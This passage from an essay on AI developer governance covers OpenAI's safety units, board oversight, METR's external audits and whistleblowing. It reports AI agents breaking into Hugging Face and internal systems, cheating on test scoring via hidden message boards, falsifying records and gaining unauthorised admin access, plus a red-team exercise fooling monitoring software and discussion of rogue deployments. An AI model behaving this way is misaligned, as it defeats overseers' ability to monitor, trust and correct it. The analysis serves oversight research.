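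Finally, the auditors read the minutes and interview staff to see whether any release went ahead despite an unresolved safety objection. Two did, and the minutes record who overruled the objection and why for only one of them. The auditors also look for releases that the policy stopped or changed. If they find none among the fourteen, the models may all have been safe, or the reviewers may never have been able to block a release.

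In their report to the board, the auditors rate each problem, recommend a remedy, and name a manager responsible for it and a deadline. They might recommend removing the nine accounts and programming the release system to reject any model whose fingerprint doesn't match the approved one. Auditors who could read only policy documents would have found just the emergency clause.

OpenAI's framework allowed its leaders to make decisions without its safety advisory group, so a compliance audit would find no violation when they did. Auditors could still tell the board how often this happened, which the directors might not know.

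### Objections

Schuett warned that audits would cause friction with release schedules. The safety staff who run the tests would have to give interviews and find documents for the auditors, which could leave them less time for safety work. The audit described above avoids much of this problem because it relies mostly on logs and minutes. A sole developer would also have less reason to worry about a six-week delay, unless its leaders feared competition from a foreign project.

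A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Few people understand both auditing and large AI models, and recruits from the safety team might have to audit controls they had designed, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. A sole developer would have few outside experts to bring in, so it might have to begin with governance audits, which need the least technical knowledge.

Schuett also doubted that auditors could stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Directors may be reluctant to contradict a founder, who perhaps chose them, and in that case a rule that only the board can dismiss the auditor does little to help.

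A fully independent board might also hear about a problem and do nothing, and internal auditors cannot force it to act. But the board could adopt a rule in advance that the release system must block new models while a serious finding is past its deadline. The directors could repeal the rule, but they would have to do it on the record.

Anthropic must share the unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees. If a developer did the same with audit findings, those employees would know which problems the board had left unfixed, and they might be the only people outside the leadership who knew.

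## OpenAI's safety units from 2023 to 2026

A company's framework can name a safety officer or committee, but managers still decide from year to year who does the safety work, what resources they get and whom they report to. Since 2023 OpenAI has run four specialised safety units. It has closed three and disputes a report that it has closed the fourth.

### Four units and their leaders

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, together cover most of the units' history.

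| Unit | Job | Leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Work out how to build AI smarter than people safely | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Dissolved in May 2024, after both left |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how ready the company and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage | Disbanded in October 2024, when Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keep the company's work true to its mission | Joshua Achiam | Disbanded in February 2026, after 16 months |
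| Preparedness | Measure and limit catastrophic risks from models | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later Dylan Scandinaro | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI made its biggest public promise to Superalignment, 20% of the company's computing power. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the promised amount. Every research team at an AI company wants the same chips, and managers can easily postpone a long-term project that has no product to ship. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its main research division.

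AGI Readiness could give advice but not make decisions, as Brundage's title of Senior Advisor suggests. Brundage left after more than six years at OpenAI, citing limits on publishing as one reason, and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Achiam became "chief futurist" when Mission Alignment closed, but had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

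In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that other teams were doing some of the research that the closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness units had done. He also said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's lawyers, suggested to the same jury that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

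All four units changed as their leaders left or moved to other jobs. The units seem to have depended more on particular people than on any rule. If a rule had required them, OpenAI would have had to replace each leader, as a large American bank must when its chief risk officer leaves.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Preparedness team judged whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, was built around these assessments. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry, the team's head, to research on AI reasoning. Candela took over, then stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams already shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run that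 work.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the areas it had covered, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost their job. After about five months in charge, Scandinaro moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

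OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that strong research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Neither side disputes that different people are now responsible for different risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters less than whether anyone compares the risks and can tell the company's leaders to stop. OpenAI says Jain can compare the risks. But under the July reorganisation Jain's superior also runs research, so an objection to a research project has to go through someone with a stake in it.

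### The Safety Advisory Group

A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group has survived these changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how it works. Before a release, staff test the model and send the group a report on what it can do. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision.

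The chief executive or that delegate also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leaders can act without waiting for it. This prevents a slow committee from holding up an urgent fix, but it also leaves the group with no power to block a decision.

Still, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Employees who ask can therefore find out if the chief executive has overruled the group.

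### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors, and its power over releases has grown. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), it could only make recommendations to the board, and chief executive Sam Altman was a member. By September, Altman was no longer a member. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI named Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release.

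OpenAI's later documents are not fully consistent about the powers of the committee and the board. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release, without mentioning the rest of the board. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework gave only the board the power to reverse a decision.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and the original nonprofit kept control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's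 actions on safety and security.

Kolter cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. A chief executive therefore cannot quietly abolish this check, a protection that none of the four staff units had.

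The agreement is less clear about the committee's power before a model is released. The approval right appears to cover how the company develops models, so it might extend to training and to internal use, which is probably the riskiest step. But the contract is not public, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring.

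Late in 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays but declined to say whether it ever had, as UNB reported. Under oath the following May, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had delayed other models too, and that management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain notes that the details of when and why remain unknown. The testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is real, but it does not show what would happen if management refused a request.

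The committee's independence also has limits. When UNB published its report, Kolter's three colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, a commitment that also appears in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. The campaign also found no public sign that the part-time committee had its own staff.

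### The slowdown of August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days.

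OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring the models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

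The slowdown was a real sacrifice for a company with close rivals. But it came weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and in its 18 August announcement the company cited the break-in as one reason for slowing down, so nobody can tell how much caution the framework would have produced without a scandal.

OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. Both announcements use "we" and name no person or committee. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have assessed the test results, and Altman or a delegate would have decided. It is not known whether Kolter's committee took part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an independent check worked in August or the company's leaders chose to be careful, which would be easier to reverse.

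It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have written down. In OpenAI's defence, it had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced new controls the next day. But some work on Astra continued under those controls, and OpenAI, which wanted to continue, also judged whether they were adequate.

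The campaign reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would have access to the full cyber abilities.

One rule from August is worth copying. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The people who want to continue have to prove their case, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch the burden fell on those who wanted to delay. Because three teams share the duty to pause, each might wait for another to act. Naming one person on each shift who must order the pause would easily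 fix that.

### Three dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was helping lead the company's work on safety cases.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the company was still developing its policies on the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, the department failed to do so, and Wang reported accidentally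 opening a sensitive message within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of danger. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking a story to the news site The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

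ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that an investigation found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no specifics. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called the meeting, and that the company said orally, but not in writing, that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR.

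An outsider cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially if its models might be worth stealing, and privacy law or fairness may keep it from publishing its evidence. The three researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a written rule that colleagues and managers routinely ignored. Nobody appears to have published an independent finding by early December 2026.

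Whoever is right about the dismissals, if the researchers' account of the old working norms is accurate, employees who deal with outside evaluators cannot tell which conversations might get them fired. The letter's three requests are that OpenAI write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, and not make its models harder to monitor. OpenAI could accept the first request without conceding anything about the dismissals.

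It could also require the Safety and Security Committee to review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who tests models or deals with outside evaluators. Someone who had leaked secrets would still lose their job, perhaps after a week's suspension, and colleagues would know that someone outside management had checked the reason. Korbak's account suggests why management should not review dismissals alone, since the head of the safety organisation delivered the news.

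### What safety staff stand to lose

OpenAI, like most AI companies, pays its staff partly in shares, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. If a reviewer holds $4 million of them and delaying an important model would lower the company's value by 5%, recommending the delay would cost the reviewer $200,000 on paper. A careful person might recommend it anyway, but a company that relies on this is asking its reviewers to act against their own financial interests when the stakes are highest.

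The agreement with California partly deals with this problem by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. It places no such duty on employees, including the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and does not address what they own. Directors can also have conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

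Safety researchers also need chips and cooperation from the people whose work they might delay. Superalignment reportedly never got its 20% share of OpenAI's computing power, while the monitoring system did get its 20% in August 2026, although the two figures measure different things. The likely reason is that OpenAI had made monitoring a condition of running its strongest models, so the research teams could not use those models without it. Superalignment had only a promise when it competed with other teams for computing power. An AGI developer could protect safety research in the same way, for instance by letting the next big run start only after the safety team has used its quota.

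OpenAI's safety leadership has changed often. Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five months and Candela for about eight. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, and Heidecke both left the company in July 2026. A new head needs time to learn which tests to trust and who tends to exaggerate, and may leave before they can use that knowledge in an argument. Members of the advisory group also know that management will decide within a year whether they stay on it.

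Some turnover has innocent causes. Axios quotes a source who saw the summer's wider wave of departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, and several of those who left ran sales or operations. People also leave for better jobs. John Schulman, who had led alignment work, went to Anthropic in 2024, and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, joined a start-up. Their knowledge stayed in the industry, but it would have been wasted if OpenAI had been the only developer.

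### Beside the engineers or apart from them

Chen argues that safety staff should work inside research so they can shape a model from the start instead of inspecting it just before launch. When OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, several safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. The Next Web describes how a central unit can also be ignored, filing warnings while the people who build the models carry on.

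OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. The company still had a Preparedness team, at least in name, during the weeks when its models were escaping their test environments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company was not monitoring the models involved because it had underestimated what they could do. The Preparedness team's purpose was to estimate what models can do. However, OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams more than a year earlier, so the episode is weak evidence of how a strong separate team would have performed.

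Critics reply that safety staff who report to a head of research have less power to delay a product, and that no single team now sees all the risks. OpenAI's own framework shows why the second point matters. It treats a model's hacking skill and its ability to act alone for long periods as separate subjects, but warns that a model with enough of both could get round the company's safeguards and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each find an acceptable result in their own area even though the combination was dangerous.

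A separate team can also be held accountable for its advice. When Preparedness owned the assessment, regulators and staff knew whom to ask. Now that senior people in several teams share the work, each can reasonably say that someone else made the final judgement. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing who signed each assessment, and it has now at least named Jain as the executive in charge.

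The main argument for embedding safety staff with engineers is that they learn more about the work, and the main objection is that they have less authority. A developer could give them both, as in nuclear safety, by putting the people who look for dangers beside the engineers and having a small separate group combine their results and advise on whether to proceed. The embedded staff would still need a way to reach that group without a research manager's permission.

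At OpenAI, such a group would fit naturally under Kolter's committee. It would need perhaps ten evaluators with their own computing budget, who could rerun the most important tests and combine the separate risk assessments. The agreement with California already requires the company to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, but almost all of its members also sit on the company's board.

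## Outside reviewers inside AI companies: METR in 2026

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Unlike OpenAI's safety staff, it does not work for the company it checks. In 2026 it did three pieces of work on models or records that AI companies normally keep private. It had no power to stop anything, could learn only what a company agreed to show it, and could publish only what their agreement allowed.

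METR is funded by donations. It has not taken money from AI companies, and it turns down donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. The companies give it access to models and free credits to run them. It therefore depends on them for access but not for salaries, so no AI company can cut a reviewer's raise as Boeing's managers could.

### Four companies at once

In May METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how their own staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on the negotiations. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published (backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*).

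In its report, METR examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

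Some of the best evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, the software had no access to the researcher's notes, and with access it would have caught the plan almost immediately. Models still reasoned in readable language on hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning would probably work. That conclusion relied partly on the companies' own statements about how they trained their models.

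### A confidential test of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for secrets, and it changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

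OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the May project. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if the cheating attempts were excluded. METR did not trust any of these numbers. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores OpenAI provided.

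METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol misbehaving and shared the incidents, because this suggested that the company would catch worse behaviour too. In hindsight, that was too generous. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, the day METR published. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed by then, or had told METR.

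### Six days at OpenAI

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of unmonitored agents on a test of hacking skill, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

OpenAI then let in two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for six days over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free credits that it valued at about $400,000, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what they were trying to do and whether they hid it. OpenAI added the question of whether the test's design had contributed. That was worth asking because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but it was also the question most likely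 to shift some blame away from the company.

The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could describe the terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had over a hundred. METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it.

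METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified part of those records, though only in small experiments as far as METR could tell. This should worry any company that relies on such records to check its models.

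The outsiders also made OpenAI's evidence more complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of a break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had sent each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An internal team could have done the same check, but METR had a stronger reason to do it because its name would be on the report.

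The investigation's main weakness was that METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read evidence that people could not read themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol. One of METR's copies summarised an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR caught no deliberate lies from its copies, but it could not rule them out.

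In July, METR had called for independent researchers to trace such behaviour back to its causes in training, which it acknowledged could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). It was instead given six days and had no mandate to examine training.

A footnote in the August report describes a subtler limit. METR was "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and few reviewers are so candid. But rules about money would not remove this pressure, because METR's work depends on companies inviting it back.

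### The senator's questions

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seven questions. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused any request from METR or Redwood, and whether they had received data about an abandoned German website where OpenAI's agents had posted nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks.

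METR had already addressed part of this in its report. It could examine only the agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last seven days of that period. METR described OpenAI as forthcoming within those limits, although METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The senator was therefore right that OpenAI had restricted the audit, but mostly through the choice of dates and questions.

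That choice left open whether OpenAI had missed the German posts or had known about them. Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice the posts, but also cited researchers who believed that it knew about them by June and tried to cut off access. If OpenAI's monitors missed the posts for weeks, the company needs better ones, but if managers knew and told nobody outside, the problem is more serious and better monitors would not fix it.

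Blumenthal wants Congress to require independent audits. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* similarly suggested access like the National Transportation Safety Board's after an air crash, required by law when an incident is serious enough.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit is slow and adversarial, but a court can order a company to hand over documents about its safeguards, which METR had agreed not to examine.

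### Employee-like access

METR had tested Sol in the form that OpenAI meant to release. But about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so no test of a finished product would have covered them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this reason that outsiders need to work inside a company throughout development, with the same access as its employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would do such work itself, but its argument fits what happened in July.

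On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), this followed a similar pledge by Anthropic. Soon afterwards OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

The agreements give evaluators more than METR had in June. METR may choose what to look for in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample intermediate versions of the model and its monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish anything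 it learned only from talking to employees, though it can say so if OpenAI refuses.

These terms still fall short of employee-like access. OpenAI offered evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet Altman's pledge. By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Transluce said that it did not have employee-level access either. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it could still widen the access, but it has not yet kept the promise.

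### Four levels of assurance

Audits with such different terms are hard to compare, and a reader may mistake a narrow one for a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, previously ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness unit.

AAL-1 was the highest level that outside reviewers were reaching in January 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess the company's risks as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. At AAL-3 auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.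 Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either AAL-3 or AAL-4.

METR's June evaluation looks like AAL-1. The May report was closer to AAL-2, because it covered how four companies used and monitored their models, and one researcher tested the monitoring from inside. The August investigation examined a single event in much more detail, but METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to accept the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

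Brundage and colleagues also want rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, which should include any shares in the developer. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on the other side. Because an auditor paid by its client has a reason to please it, they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Brundage's coauthors include staff from METR and Apollo, which would gain work from such a system but would also have to follow these rules.

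### One developer, one client

METR relied on comparisons throughout 2026. In May, it could report that monitoring systems varied in quality because it had seen systems at several companies. When its measurement of Sol failed in June, it partly used the long-term trend in AI capabilities across the industry instead. An auditor of a sole developer would see one monitoring system and one family of models far ahead of all others, and could not tell whether either was unusual.

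The auditor would also need AI to read the logs, and would have to choose between the developer's own model and a much weaker one. It could test either model with planted cases. If it added 50 transcripts with known misconduct to 1,300 real ones and the model flagged 40 of the 50, the model would probably miss about a fifth of such cases. But a model that protects other agents might recognise the planted transcripts and report only those, so people would still have to read a random sample.

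Auditors would also have difficulty finding independent staff. Today they can hire experts from companies they are not currently examining. Under a monopoly, almost everyone who had worked on the most advanced models would be a current or former employee of the developer. A two-year wait before former employees could audit the developer would make them more independent, but their knowledge would be two years old. Exempting them from the wait, under the same limits as recruits to an inspector general's office, would probably be less harmful.

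The most important change under a sole AGI developer would be that METR had no second client. In May, a company that refused to take part would have stood out beside those that agreed, and Altman's promise in September followed a rival's. A sole developer that shut out its auditor would face no such comparison, and the auditor would have nothing left to audit. METR's worry about its next invitation would be far stronger if only one company could invite it. Free credits would also become a form of pressure. METR used about $400,000 worth in six days, and at that rate a team working 250 days a year would need nearly $17 million worth.

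The law would have to guarantee the auditor access and computing time, as it would for resident inspectors. It could also let the auditor choose its own questions and dates. It could provide funding for two audit teams to check the same records separately, so that each could expose the other's mistakes. Someone other than the developer, such as a judge with a security clearance, would settle disputes over redactions.

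A sole developer would reasonably object that outsiders might leak its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes ways to reduce this risk. METR sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, which they refer to by code names. These precautions also prevent a researcher's colleagues from checking work they are not allowed to know about.

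A sole AGI developer would lose little by letting Apollo keep its right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see. Today such a statement can embarrass a company in front of customers, investors and staff who can go elsewhere. If they had no alternative, the statement would work only if a regulator, a court or Congress could force the developer to give access.

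## Whistleblowing when there is only one employer

An outside auditor sees what the developer has agreed to show it, but employees see far more in their daily work. A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command.

Suppose an engineer at a sole AGI developer notices that someone has switched off the monitoring on a group of AI agents helping to design the next model. A manager says the directors know, but the engineer doubts it. The engineer could use the company's hotline, write to the state attorney general, approach a member of Congress or call a journalist.

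The law may protect some of these choices and not others, depending on whether the engineer is an employee or a contractor, whether the problem is illegal or merely dangerous, and whether the law covers reports to that recipient. Protection also depends on what a court can do if the company retaliates. Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*), and turning off a monitor may not be illegal.

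### Who speaks up, and what it costs them

Employees expose a lot of corporate wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. One reason is that employees can learn about a fraud by doing their jobs.

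In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing much of their former role. These are the employees' own accounts. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds, so it can't show how many people saw fraud and kept quiet.

Money seems to make people more willing to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large.

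The most relevant study for a sole developer is probably *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). When American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly, workers filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces. The study covered ordinary workers and hazards, but it suggests that people consider what will happen to them if they are fired when deciding whether to report a hazard.

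In a survey published in 2021 by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Employers probably did not become that much worse in four years, so some of the rise may reflect how people answered the questions.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered little protection, and Kokotajlo kept the money because of the press coverage.

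In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks, to encourage open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection, because most of what they feared was not yet illegal.

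OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's scaling policy also covers anonymous reports and retaliation. Employees can hold a company to a published policy, but the company still decides whether a dismissal was retaliation.

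It is often very hard for anyone not involved to judge whether an employee was fired in retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company takes a warning from how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case. That seems right even if OpenAI's account is true, because her colleagues cannot tell whether it is.

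### What California protects

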